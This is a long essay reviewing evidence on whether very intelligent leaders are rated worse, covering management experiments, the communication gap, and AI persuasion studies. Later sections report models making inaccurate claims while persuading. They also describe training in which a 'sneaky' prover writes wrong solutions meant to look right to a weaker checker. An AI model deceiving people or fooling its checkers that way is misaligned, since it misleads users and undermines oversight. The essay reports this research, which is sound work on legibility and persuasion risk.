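Each manager's contribution is estimated from only four teams, so the estimates are noisy. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that only about a fifth of the variation in these estimates reflects real differences between managers and the rest is chance. Correcting for this would raise the correlation with intelligence from .22 to about .5, though with a wide margin of error.

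The same noise makes a ceiling hard to detect in the experiment. Weidmann and colleagues allowed for curved effects of problem-solving skill in one of their checks, but in their main analyses they modeled the relation between intelligence and managerial contribution as a straight line. If they had added a squared term, they would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a curve that explained 3.4% of the true variation. A sample of 186 would also include only about four managers more than two SDs above the sample average.

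### People who wanted to be in charge

The researchers chose managers by lottery in 19 of the 39 sessions and gave the job to those who had said they wanted it most in the other 20. Teams under these volunteers scored 0.13 SDs lower than teams under lottery managers (p = .09), and about 0.10 SDs lower after the researchers controlled for the members' skills. This is weak evidence that volunteers are worse managers, but they were clearly not much better than managers chosen at random.

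People who wanted to manage tended to be extraverted, comfortable with risk and male. They also overrated their own performance more than others did. Among the volunteers who became managers, those who thought most highly of their people skills did worse on the emotion-reading test (a correlation of −.37), and those who described themselves as extraverted contributed less to their teams. Intelligence was only weakly related to wanting the job, and that relation was statistically uncertain.

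The people who become leaders are not necessarily the ones who lead best. The confident volunteers may have impressed their workers or annoyed them. The articles include no ratings of the managers by their teams, so we can't tell which from this experiment.

### Store managers

The field evidence on intelligence is less favorable. Weidmann and colleagues tested store managers at a South American grocery chain and estimated each one's effect on sales using managers' moves between stores. Among 94 managers, those who scored one SD higher on the economic game had, on average, an effect on sales 0.19 SDs higher. For the intelligence test, the figure was −0.03 (standard error 0.09). Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) call skill measures strong predictors of store sales in the abstract of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version, *How do you identify a good manager?*, but in the 2025 results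 that was true of the game and not of the intelligence test.

The result may be flat because the chain had already filtered its managers for intelligence, or because running a grocery store depends more on allocating staff and stock than on solving abstract puzzles. An inverted U could also produce a correlation of zero, and the published regressions can't exclude one because they include only a straight-line term. Even so, the simplest interpretation is that intelligence made little difference to sales in these stores, and it would be a mistake to cite the laboratory result without this one.

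### Leaders of human and AI teams

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), Weidmann, Xu and Deming extended the method by having each of 249 people lead six teams of three humans and six teams of three AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each puzzle, such as working out why a machine had broken down, the team members held different clues. They could write only to the leader, who had to collect the clues and estimate how likely each of five answers was.

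A leader one SD above average raised a team's score by about 0.65 SDs, or about 0.55 after the researchers controlled for the leader's own puzzle skill, intelligence and typing speed. People who led humans well also tended to lead AI agents well. The correlation was .81 when the researchers corrected for measurement error, and .69 when they also controlled for those individual skills. The best predictors of success included intelligence, economic decision-making and skill at reading emotions. Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but did not write significantly more words.

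The comparison offers an indirect test of one explanation for the 2017 finding. If human followers held back because a very bright leader intimidated or irritated them, intelligence should have helped more with AI followers, which presumably don't react that way. But nearly the same traits predicted success with both. Scores on the emotion-reading test correlated slightly more strongly with success leading humans (.45) than AI followers (.37), but the difference wasn't significant. This counts against a strong reluctance to work for intelligent people in general, but it can't rule out one that begins at an IQ of 140, because the reported analyses don't test whether the relation curves. The researchers asked leaders to rate themselves but don't report any ratings of leaders by their followers.

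### Doing well and being rated well

These results don't refute the finding of Antonakis and colleagues, because they measure income, health, puzzle scores and grocery sales rather than opinions of a leader. A manager could raise sales every year while the staff complain that nobody understands the plan, and the sales figures and the staff's ratings would both be accurate. David Deming, who worked on both experiments, says in Harvard Gazette's *You want to be boss. You probably won’t be good at it* that good managers are sometimes "quiet but effective." A questionnaire that asks whether the manager inspires people could easily underrate someone like that.

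Followers in the experiments also needed to understand very little. A worker who hears "switch to the number problems" can obey without knowing why, and a team member in the clue puzzles only has to answer questions. Simonton's theory predicts that intelligence becomes a drawback when a leader has to persuade people with an argument they can't follow. Neither task required such persuasion, so intelligence could help without that drawback.

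However, evidence on pay and promotion is in some indirect tension with the 2017 finding. Bosses' opinions influence both, so a heavy penalty for very intelligent people at work should lower their incomes somewhat, but Brown and colleagues found no downside. In a follow-up of 73 managers from the Essex experiment, those who scored one SD higher on the intelligence test received 0.13 more promotions a year (p = .01). Any penalty in ratings must therefore be too small to outweigh the advantages of intelligence for most people, or else specific to certain jobs, such as managing a department, and the 2017 data are compatible with both possibilities.

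The surveys refute the popular claim that an IQ above 120 is useless or harmful in general. If outcomes generally declined above 120, the four cohorts would have shown larger bends, and a general plateau is hard to reconcile with the differences in doctorates, patents and incomes within the top 1%. The narrower claim that very bright managers get lower ratings remains open.

### A study that could settle the question

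A decisive study would combine the strengths of the two lines of research by measuring the intelligence of leaders and followers, assigning leaders to groups at random, and recording both the group's results and the followers' opinions. Random assignment would address the worry that companies promote very bright people for the wrong reasons, provided the leaders had not volunteered or got the job through an earlier promotion.

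The groups should differ in average IQ, say 95, 110 and 125. A leader with an IQ of 130 would then be 35 points ahead of one group and 5 points ahead of another, and the researchers could see whether ratings depend on the gap or on the leader's own score. Simonton predicts that ratings will peak at a higher leader IQ in groups with a higher average. If the peak stays at 120 in every group, his explanation is wrong even if the inverted U is real.

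Recruiting enough very intelligent leaders would be the hardest part. With ratings as noisy as those in the 2017 study, detecting a moderate decline would take about 300 leaders above the peak if their IQs followed a normal distribution, with most of them only just above it. If their IQs were spread evenly between 120 and 150, about 145 leaders would be enough. But a third of them would need IQs above 140, and finding that many in the general population would mean testing about 14,000 people. Recruiting from selective universities would be quicker, but those leaders would resemble one another in other ways. The researchers would also need a test hard enough to distinguish between people at that level, and Warne points out that many standard tests can't.

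Having each leader work with several groups would reduce the noise. Six groups of three would supply 18 ratings per leader. If individual raters agreed as much as they did in the 2017 study, the average rating would have a reliability of about .77 instead of .58. AI followers would be much cheaper. The AI version of the leadership test cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version. But AI followers can't replace people here because the study is about human opinions.

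Leaders should have to explain a plan, and followers should then answer a few questions about it to show who understood. Followers should also rate the leader before and after they learn how well the group did. If the brightest leaders get low ratings at first and high ratings once the results are known, people can't judge their reasoning but will accept their results. If ratings stay low while results keep improving, Gibb was right about the crowd. If results fall as well, the 2017 headlines about less effective leaders were correct.

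Weidmann and colleagues suggest a more realistic version, in which a company rotates candidates for management through randomly chosen teams during a long probation period. They consider this the best way to measure a manager's contribution, but too expensive and disruptive for most employers. To test for a ceiling, such a company would only need to add an intelligence test for everyone and a questionnaire for the teams. The managers would work with real colleagues for months instead of with strangers for 15 minutes.

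## Evidence on the communication gap between leaders and followers

So far, only indirect evidence supports the idea that followers give lower ratings to leaders they can't understand. Antonakis and colleagues did not measure comprehension, and Inverse's *Highly Intelligent People Make Terrible Leaders, Say Scientists* noted that they had yet to determine the reason for the lower ratings. Antonakis nevertheless favors this explanation. He told the University of Lausanne that subordinates can struggle with a very intelligent leader's ideas or complex speech, which can prevent them from identifying with the leader and considering him or her effective.

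For a communication gap to make highly intelligent leaders seem less effective, they must speak in a more complicated way than others, and listeners must think less of speakers they find hard to follow. Listeners must also fail to notice the speaker's unusual ability, because they might defer to the speaker if they noticed it.

### Do more intelligent people speak less simply?

Intelligent people know more words and seem to use them in writing. Pennebaker and King (1999) found that students who used more long words in class assignments tended to have higher SAT scores and exam grades. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) cites this as evidence that a complex vocabulary can indicate an intelligent writer. But the finding may not apply to managers, because students may want to impress the professor who grades them, while a manager explaining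 a new schedule mostly wants people to follow it.

The same person's language can also change with their position. Frederik Hjorth, a Danish political scientist, measured how easy politicians were to understand in almost 1.5 million snippets of parliamentary speeches from three decades. Their language became more complex when they entered government and simpler again when they left, according to the University of Copenhagen's *When politicians gain power, their language becomes garbled* (2025). Hjorth attributes the change to technical detail, formal duties such as presenting bills, and more difficult topics. Philip Cowley, a British political scientist, points out that the effect also holds for unscripted remarks, so civil servants' drafts can't explain it.

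Psychologists have found a similar pattern with a measure called integrative complexity, which scores how many points of view a passage recognizes and how well it connects them, so a speech in short words can score high. Peter Suedfeld's review *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010) treats integrative complexity as a feature of someone's thinking in a particular situation rather than a stable trait. Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically* describes a 1981 study in which Philip Tetlock compared presidents' speeches before and after their elections. All of them except Herbert Hoover spoke with more complexity once elected, though their intelligence can't have changed much in those few months.

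Highly intelligent managers may speak less simply than other managers on average, but the job probably matters too. If companies put their brightest managers in charge of the most technical departments, those managers have to discuss harder subjects, and a less intelligent manager in the same position might be rated just as poorly.

Complex speech may also have been a bigger obstacle in the 2017 study than it would be elsewhere, because many of the raters, like the managers, probably used English as a second language. An unusual English word can confuse someone who would easily understand the same idea in Dutch or German. Any lower ratings that resulted would reflect fluency in English as much as any gap in intelligence.

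### Do people think less of writers who are hard to follow?

Daniel Oppenheimer, then a psychologist at Princeton, asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. About 86% said yes. He then ran five experiments to see whether the strategy works.

In the first experiment, students read part of an application essay for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read versions in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or only every third one, with its longest entry in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Because mechanical replacement can produce awkward prose, he next used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, one harder than the other. In the third experiment, he replaced long words in the abstract of a sociology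 dissertation with shorter ones. In the last two, he kept the wording the same but made the text physically hard to read, first with an awkward font and then with a printer low on toner.

| What made the text harder | Students | Easier version | Harder version | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | .09 |
| Harder translation of Descartes | 39 | 6.5 if named, 4.7 if anonymous | 5.6 if named, 4.0 if anonymous | .06 |
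| Original long words instead of short ones | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | .05 |
| Awkward font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | .10 |
| Low toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | .01 |

The scores in the first row combine the admission decision with the students' confidence in it, on a scale from −7 to 7. The other scores are ratings of the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The p-values are recalculated from the published test statistics, and the first also takes the moderately complex essays into account.

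In the first four experiments, readers thought less of the author when the text was harder to read. When the printer was obviously at fault, they thought more of the author. Oppenheimer suggests that people take difficulty as a bad sign unless they can see an irrelevant cause for it, in which case they overcorrect.

The statistical support for these experiments is weaker than their fame suggests. Oppenheimer reports all the effects as significant, but with two-sided tests none of the first four has a p-value clearly below .05, although the trend across the three versions of the essay has one of about .04. Four results in the same direction are more convincing than any one alone, provided that Oppenheimer did not omit unsuccessful attempts.

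It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from difficulty. Controlling for how hard readers found the text reduced the correlation between complexity and ratings from −.24 to −.14 for the essays and from −.30 to −.24 for Descartes, but only from −.213 to −.196 for the sociology abstract. If difficulty explained the whole effect, the correlation should have nearly disappeared. A single question is a crude measure of difficulty, so these figures probably understate its role. Still, some readers may have understood the long words but found them pretentious.

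The author's reputation affected the ratings more than the wording did. Students who thought they were reading Descartes rated the author about 1.7 points higher than those who thought the author was anonymous, roughly twice the effect of the easier translation. Even with the harder translation, Descartes was rated higher than the anonymous author with the easier one. A leader with a strong record may therefore be rated well despite communicating quite obscurely.

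These experiments are only a partial test of Simonton's theory, in which leaders are hard to follow because their ideas are sophisticated. The long words in Oppenheimer's texts added nothing to the content, and his readers were capable students who could probably work out the meaning. He acknowledges that a long word might make a good impression when it is the most precise one available, and that the results may not apply to conversation.

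### Do voters prefer simple speech?

Research on whether voters prefer politicians who use simple language has produced conflicting results. In an experiment by Hjorth with more than 4,000 participants, politicians received more favorable ratings when they conveyed the same content in simple language. However, in a German experiment with 3,325 participants, reported in *Let's talk populist?*, Kittel (2025) found that simple language nearly always reduced a candidate's chance of winning someone's vote. Kittel calls this result surprising in the article's supplement.

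The two experiments measured different things. Participants in Denmark rated politicians, while those in Germany chose between two candidates' statements. These statements could also differ in whom they blamed and how much they appealed to the people. Voters may like a plain speaker and still want someone who sounds more expert to govern. Kittel collected the data between December 2020 and January 2021, during the pandemic, when expertise may have mattered more than usual. These explanations are guesses, and neither experiment establishes a general preference.

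Studies of real campaigns conflict as well. In a preliminary analysis of the 2004 Democratic primary debates, the psychologist Lucian Gideon Conway found that candidates who made complex arguments did worse in later polls than those who made simple ones. Conway warned that the finding had not yet passed rigorous scientific scrutiny. *Does Complex or Simple Rhetoric Win Elections?* (Conway, Gornick et al., 2012) examined the question in presidential campaigns using integrative complexity.

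The political scientists Christian Grose and Jason Husser reached the opposite conclusion after studying major-party candidates' speeches from 1976 to 2004. According to the political science site Good Authority, people were more likely to vote for a candidate whose speeches were more sophisticated. The period includes only eight elections, so a few eloquent candidates who were popular for other reasons could have produced the result.

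Grose and Husser's comparison of voters is more informative because it bears directly on comprehension. If voters penalize candidates they can't understand, sophisticated speeches should put off the least educated. In Vanderbilt University's *Presidential oratory trumps ideology for some voters, says VU political scientist* (2008), Grose says that voters prefer candidates who "speak their language." But he describes sophisticated speech as winning over fewer of the less educated voters, not as driving them away. This fits a diminishing benefit better than a penalty that grows with the gap.

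The success of populist politicians is also weak evidence for a preference for simplicity. Journalists emphasized a test that put the speech announcing Donald Trump's 2016 campaign at a fourth-grade reading level and Hillary Clinton's at a seventh-grade level. Duncan McDonnell and Stefano Ondelli later compared about a million words from four populists and their rivals. Chicago Policy Review's *Debunked* explains that their results challenge the assumption that right-wing populists speak more simply.

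*Can Simple Language Affect Voters' Political Knowledge and Their Beliefs About Politicians?* (Bischof and Senninger, 2025) reports preregistered survey experiments in Germany that randomly varied the simplicity of political statements. Simpler statements increased people's political knowledge, as the comprehension explanation requires. But people also used the language to guess a politician's social and economic background. A plain speaker might therefore gain support because listeners understand the message, or because they think the speaker is one of them. Antonakis combines both effects when he describes subordinates who can't understand a leader and so don't identify with the leader, although language could affect identification without affecting comprehension.

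### Can people recognize ability far above their own?

Followers may not need to understand leaders to trust them if they can tell who is good, but the psychologist David Dunning doubts that they can tell. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) argues that most people who judge expertise have flawed expertise themselves and so fail to recognize genius or superior ideas in others. In experiments by Dunning, Jeremy Cone and colleagues, people readily agreed on who the worst performers were but failed to identify the best, according to Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say*. Voters' impressions of presidents' intelligence fit this view, since they matched experts' ratings only loosely in Cohen's survey data.

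Failing to recognize superior ability doesn't by itself produce an inverted U. Suppose that people see anyone above their own level as merely equal to themselves. Someone with ability a then perceives a leader with ability c as having the smaller of the two. In a group with a normal distribution, measured in SDs from its average, the leader's average perceived ability is:

$$-\left[\varphi(c) - c\,(1-\Phi(c))\right]$$

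Here φ is again the height of the bell curve, and Φ is the share of the group below a given point. Perceived ability is −0.40 for an average leader, −0.08 for a leader one SD above average, −0.01 at two SDs and almost exactly zero at three. The curve flattens quickly but never turns down, so a brilliant leader's last 15 IQ points raise perceived ability very little but don't lower it.

A decline requires followers to hold false beliefs as well as lack knowledge. For example, a follower might answer ten questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and get the six easiest right but fall for the wrong answer on the other four. A colleague who makes the same four mistakes would then seem to have a perfect score, and one who gets everything right would seem to have made four errors. The worst performers are easier to spot because they also miss questions that the follower can answer. Dunning's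 chapter *Dunning Kruger Effect* makes the related point that false beliefs about a subject can hide people's own ignorance from them.

This difference matters for interpreting a simulation by the German sociologist Mato Nagel. According to the magazine GOOD, Nagel assumed that voters can't recognize abilities greater than their own, and found that only candidates slightly better than average won. But in a two-way race, voters who can't tell a good candidate from an excellent one should split their votes between the two, and the excellent one should get a few more from voters who can. For the excellent candidate to lose consistently, some voters have to prefer the merely good one.

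Dunning's work on judging others grew out of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill overestimate their own performance. Critics argue that weak students can look overconfident even if they notice their mistakes as well as anyone else, simply because everyone guesses a similar score. On one logic test with 20 questions, the bottom quarter of students got 10 right on average and the top quarter got 17, but both groups guessed they had got about 14, according to Scientific American. This criticism concerns how people judge themselves, so it doesn't refute the experiments on judging others, but it does weaken the theory behind them.

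### Other explanations for lower ratings

Colleagues might also give very intelligent leaders lower ratings for reasons unrelated to comprehension. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where the penalty should appear | Would clearer explanations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Followers can't understand the leader | Mainly in ratings by less intelligent subordinates | Yes |
| The leader seems unlike the group | Also among followers who understand everything, especially if they identify strongly with the group | Partly |
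| The leader threatens others' standing | Mainly in ratings by ambitious peers | No |
| The leader is impatient | Among people the leader interrupts or neglects, whatever their intelligence | Only if the leader also listens |
| The leader copes badly with stress | In crises or conflicts with a boss, and in the group's results as well | Not much |

The 2017 data show no effect on the unfavorable leadership styles, which counts against both threat and simple dislike as explanations. This result is less of a problem for the idea that the leader seems unlike the group, since people can feel distant from a manager without thinking that the manager neglects the job.

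The differences between the favorable styles also give the communication account little support. If poor communication were the main problem, ratings should fall most steeply for styles that depend on conveying ideas. But the published declines were among the shallowest for inspiring motivation and encouraging new ideas, and much steeper for monitoring the business environment and clearing subordinates' path to goals. With only 171 managers, these differences could easily be chance. Ratings of less visible work may also depend on communication, since colleagues may learn about it only if the manager explains it. Still, the pattern fits a manager who neglects practical obstacles at least as well as one whom colleagues find hard to understand.

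None of these studies measured impatience directly. A leader who sees the answer at once may stop listening before others have finished, and they may resent it even if they agree with the answer. Researchers could use recordings of meetings to distinguish this from followers' failure to understand the leader. If impatience is the cause, ratings should depend on how often the leader interrupts and not on how well followers can explain the plan afterward.

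The stress explanation has the most research behind it. Beginning in the 1970s, the psychologist Fred Fiedler studied military and other leaders and found that more intelligent leaders performed better when they were under little stress, particularly from their boss. Under high stress, this association disappeared or reversed, and experience became a better predictor of performance. The 2004 meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies supports part of this, since it found that intelligence was more strongly related to leadership when leaders were under little stress.

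Stress could also make leaders harder to follow. In 1993 Fiedler and two colleagues wrote about "babble," a tendency of more intelligent leaders to talk more but contribute fewer ideas under stress. In 2002 Pennebaker and a colleague analyzed the press conferences of New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani. Oppenheimer cites their work as showing that people use more big words when they feel insecure, and he suggests that leaders facing crucial decisions might undermine others' confidence in them this way. In such cases, listeners would be right to complain that the leader wasn't making sense, and being more intelligent wouldn't help them understand.

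Fiedler's results explain why intelligence helps in some situations and not in others, but not why ratings should peak at an IQ of about 120. They also predict that the group will perform worse under stress, while the comprehension explanation allows a leader to do well and still get poor ratings.

The same meta-analysis found that leadership is more closely related to how intelligent people think a leader is than to the leader's test scores. Some of this is probably a halo effect, in which people who admire a leader also assume the leader is clever. But the finding still suggests that looking intelligent is usually an advantage, so a leader who seems unlike the group must put people off through something more specific, such as an aloof manner.

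### Can leaders learn to close the gap?

If the problem is how leaders speak, they should be able to address it. In Scientific American, Antonakis essentially advises them to speak "in charismatic ways" and offers Barack Obama as a model, but that example is debatable. According to Inverse, critics often said Obama's speeches catered only to a highly educated elite, and Good Authority used Grose and Husser's findings to explain his support among the upper and upper-middle classes.

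Better evidence comes from a test of charisma training by Antonakis, Marika Fenley and Sue Liechti in 2011. They randomly assigned 34 middle managers to a training group or a control group and collected ratings from coworkers before the training and three months later. In a second study, 41 MBA students gave a speech, learned techniques for speaking with more charisma, and gave the speech again six weeks later for independent raters to judge. Across the two studies, the training raised ratings of charisma by about 0.62 SDs.

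This is large compared with the supposed penalty for intelligence. On the parabola that Antonakis and colleagues fitted in 2017, a manager one SD above the peak in intelligence is rated about 0.3 SDs lower than one at the peak, and a manager with an IQ of roughly 135 to 138 is rated 0.62 SDs lower. If the training raised other ratings as much as it raised charisma, it could cancel the loss for such a manager. But the 2011 studies did not test whether the training works as well for very intelligent people. The training also covers more than clear explanation, including gestures and emotional appeals, so its success wouldn't show that followers' poor comprehension had been the obstacle.

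Politicians already simplify their speech when it suits them, as the Danish ministers did after leaving office. Khokhlov and Baturo (2025) argue in *Autocratic Audiences and Linguistic Complexity* that authoritarian officials do the same, speaking more simply in regions where protest is likely and support for the regime is low. Those regions often have more educated populations, so the officials speak more plainly to the people best able to follow complicated speech. They evidently consider how much they need to persuade the audience as well as how much it can understand.

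This makes it doubtful that very intelligent leaders can't simplify, but Simonton's theory requires only that they have reasons not to. One reason is that more intelligent listeners may find simple language unsophisticated. Oppenheimer's third experiment is evidence against this, because Stanford students thought a dissertation's author was more intelligent when Oppenheimer replaced the long words with shorter ones, but Kittel's experiment supports it. Oppenheimer points out that experts may also react differently from students, because they find jargon easier to read and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

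### How much of the penalty could comprehension explain?

A rough calculation suggests that difficult wording alone accounts for only a small part of the decline in ratings at high intelligence. In Oppenheimer's first three experiments, the correlation between complexity and ratings averaged about −.25. If the correlation between managers' intelligence and the complexity of their wording is .3, which is a guess, a manager one SD higher in intelligence would lose about 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 SDs in ratings because of wording. The published slope at a Wonderlic score of 35 was −.61, but it would be about −.34 if the peak is actually at a score of 30. Wording would therefore explain between an eighth and a fifth of the decline. If the correlation between intelligence and complexity were .5, wording would explain between a fifth and a little over a third.

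Even these figures may be too high. Oppenheimer made the differences in wording much larger than those colleagues would usually hear at work, and some of the effect on his readers may have had nothing to do with comprehension. To explain the decline, the effect of wording would also have to outweigh any advantage that intelligence still brings at that level, so it would have to be larger than the slope alone suggests.

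The calculation leaves out ideas that are difficult even when a leader states them plainly. These are closer to what Simonton had in mind and could matter more than vocabulary, but none of these experiments varied the difficulty of a sound argument while keeping its wording simple. It is therefore reasonable to attribute a minority of any penalty to hard language, but the share due to hard ideas is unknown. The two problems would also need different remedies, since plain speech helps followers who are lost, but those with a firm and mistaken view may understand the leader perfectly and become more certain that the leader is wrong.

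## Experiments on whether people understand and follow more capable AI

Researchers can't raise a manager's intelligence and measure the effect on staff ratings, but they can run similar experiments with AI. They can replace a small model with a large one, limit how fast it writes, or train it to explain itself more plainly, and then measure how people respond. Most of these experiments concern persuasion, comprehension or cooperation, not leadership. They still bear on the communication explanation for the inverted U, which is right only if people lose track of what a much more capable speaker is saying and are less influenced as a result.

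### Do larger models persuade better?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

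The models differed more than ten-thousandfold in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model and a rough guide to its general ability. Each tenfold increase in compute raised persuasion by 1.6 points on average. The increase was 1.8 points among models the researchers had given identical conversational training, which is the cleaner comparison.

These figures come from straight lines fitted against the logarithm of compute, and a straight line can't reveal a peak. Persuasion does seem to decline among the largest models in the last experiment, but this is probably due to post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, with perhaps five times the compute, moved them by 10.5 points, and xAI's Grok-3, with perhaps twelve times,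 by 9.1. But an older version of GPT-4o, with the same estimated compute as the newer one and different post-training, moved them by only 8.6. That 3.2-point gap is larger than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in compute.

Post-training can also make a weak model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a small open model wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the researchers sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

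Among the identically trained models, the larger ones were more persuasive and made more accurate claims. Among models with their developers' own post-training, larger models weren't always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released over two years earlier. Accuracy also tended to fall when instructions or post-training made a model more persuasive. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive but cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Still, the false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

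Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a campaign video. The comparison favors AI because the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to recent gains in general ability, because an earlier model had not clearly outperformed human persuasion in a similar experiment. However, Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model overall and xAI's Grok the least in both experiments, although every company except xAI released a new model between the two. This suggests that persuasiveness depends on how a company trains its models as well as on how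 capable they are.

### Arguing faster than a person can

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. AI was more persuasive than the debaters even though they chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

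| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance.

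Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made much more difference. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

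That figure probably overstates the importance of facts. Chen and colleagues found that citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their views, and instructing OpenAI's GPT-5 to rely on information roughly halved its effect. Speed and length clearly helped the AI in the British experiments, but making many claims may not be the best strategy for every model.

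AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge about an issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. If long, dense replies were too hard to follow, the people who knew least should have been the hardest for AI to persuade. Knowledge of an issue isn't intelligence, but this result is still some evidence against the idea that an audience must keep up with a speaker to be influenced.

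People also couldn't easily check the claims that had persuaded them. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of .05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. People therefore changed their minds because of claims whose truth they couldn't judge, whereas under Simonton's theory, a leader has no influence over people who can't follow the reasoning.

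Most of the change had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A more basic limit of these experiments as a test of the theory is that most adults can follow an argument about British policy. A very capable AI can make arguments that its listeners easily understand, and these models evidently did. The results don't show what happens when the argument itself is too hard to follow.

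### Explaining hard texts and new ideas

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025) reports a Google study of whether AI can make difficult material easier to understand. The researchers used extracts from 31 texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. One version of Google's Gemini model rewrote each extract, following instructions that other versions had helped refine over 824 rounds by scoring practice rewrites for readability and for any information lost, added or distorted. The 4,563 participants, none of whom had studied the subject, read the original, the rewrite or both, and answered two multiple-choice questions on each text.

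Readers of the originals got 44.3% of the questions right, and readers of the rewrites got 48.2%. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20%. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew about 30% of the answers with the originals and 35% with the rewrites. The benefit was much larger for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points, and reached 38 points on one biomedical question. Each question had only about 130 answers per group, so chance could shift a single result by about ten points, but not by 38.

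Even with the simplified texts, people got more than half the questions wrong. Some may not have tried very hard, since many participants in a pilot wrote too little to be useful, which led the researchers to drop written answers. But the result also fits the distinction between hard wording and hard ideas, because a rewrite that keeps all the information also keeps any difficulty in the ideas.

Readers of the rewrites were also more confident and found the task easier. Guidroz and colleagues didn't ask them what they thought of the writer, so the trial can't show whether writers lose respect by using plain language, as Simonton supposed leaders would.

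Chess allows a harder test, because the best programs are far stronger than any person. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero and find positions that illustrate them. Some of these concepts appear to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters studied such positions and became better at solving them.

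So people can understand some of a much stronger player's ideas. But the experiment involved only four grandmasters, who are the people best prepared to understand a new idea in chess, and they improved on positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. It didn't test whether an ordinary club player could learn the same ideas.

### The cost of solutions that people can check

Researchers at OpenAI used grade school math questions to study whether people can tell if an idea is right, which is different from understanding it well enough to use it. They defined legibility as how clear and easy to check a model's reasoning is, and measured it by giving human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct.

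In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and stranger. It worked through the same question in several ways, and late in training much of what it wrote was unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors who judged the solutions became slower and less accurate, especially on questions the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

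The researchers then tried training the model, which they call the prover, alongside a smaller model called the verifier:

1. The verifier receives a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover writes new solutions. Half the time, it has instructions to be "helpful" and solve the problem correctly. Otherwise it has instructions to be "sneaky" and write a wrong solution that looks right.
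3. The prover receives a reward that depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the assigned role.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, both models return to their starting state, and the process repeats.

In the version that worked best, the reward for a solution was:

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

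V′ is the amount by which the verifier's score exceeds the average for solutions to the same problem. A helpful prover therefore gains most from solutions that are both correct and convincing to a weaker model. The sneaky role discourages the verifier from scoring solutions on tidy formatting alone, because a sneaky prover would soon produce wrong solutions that are tidily formatted.

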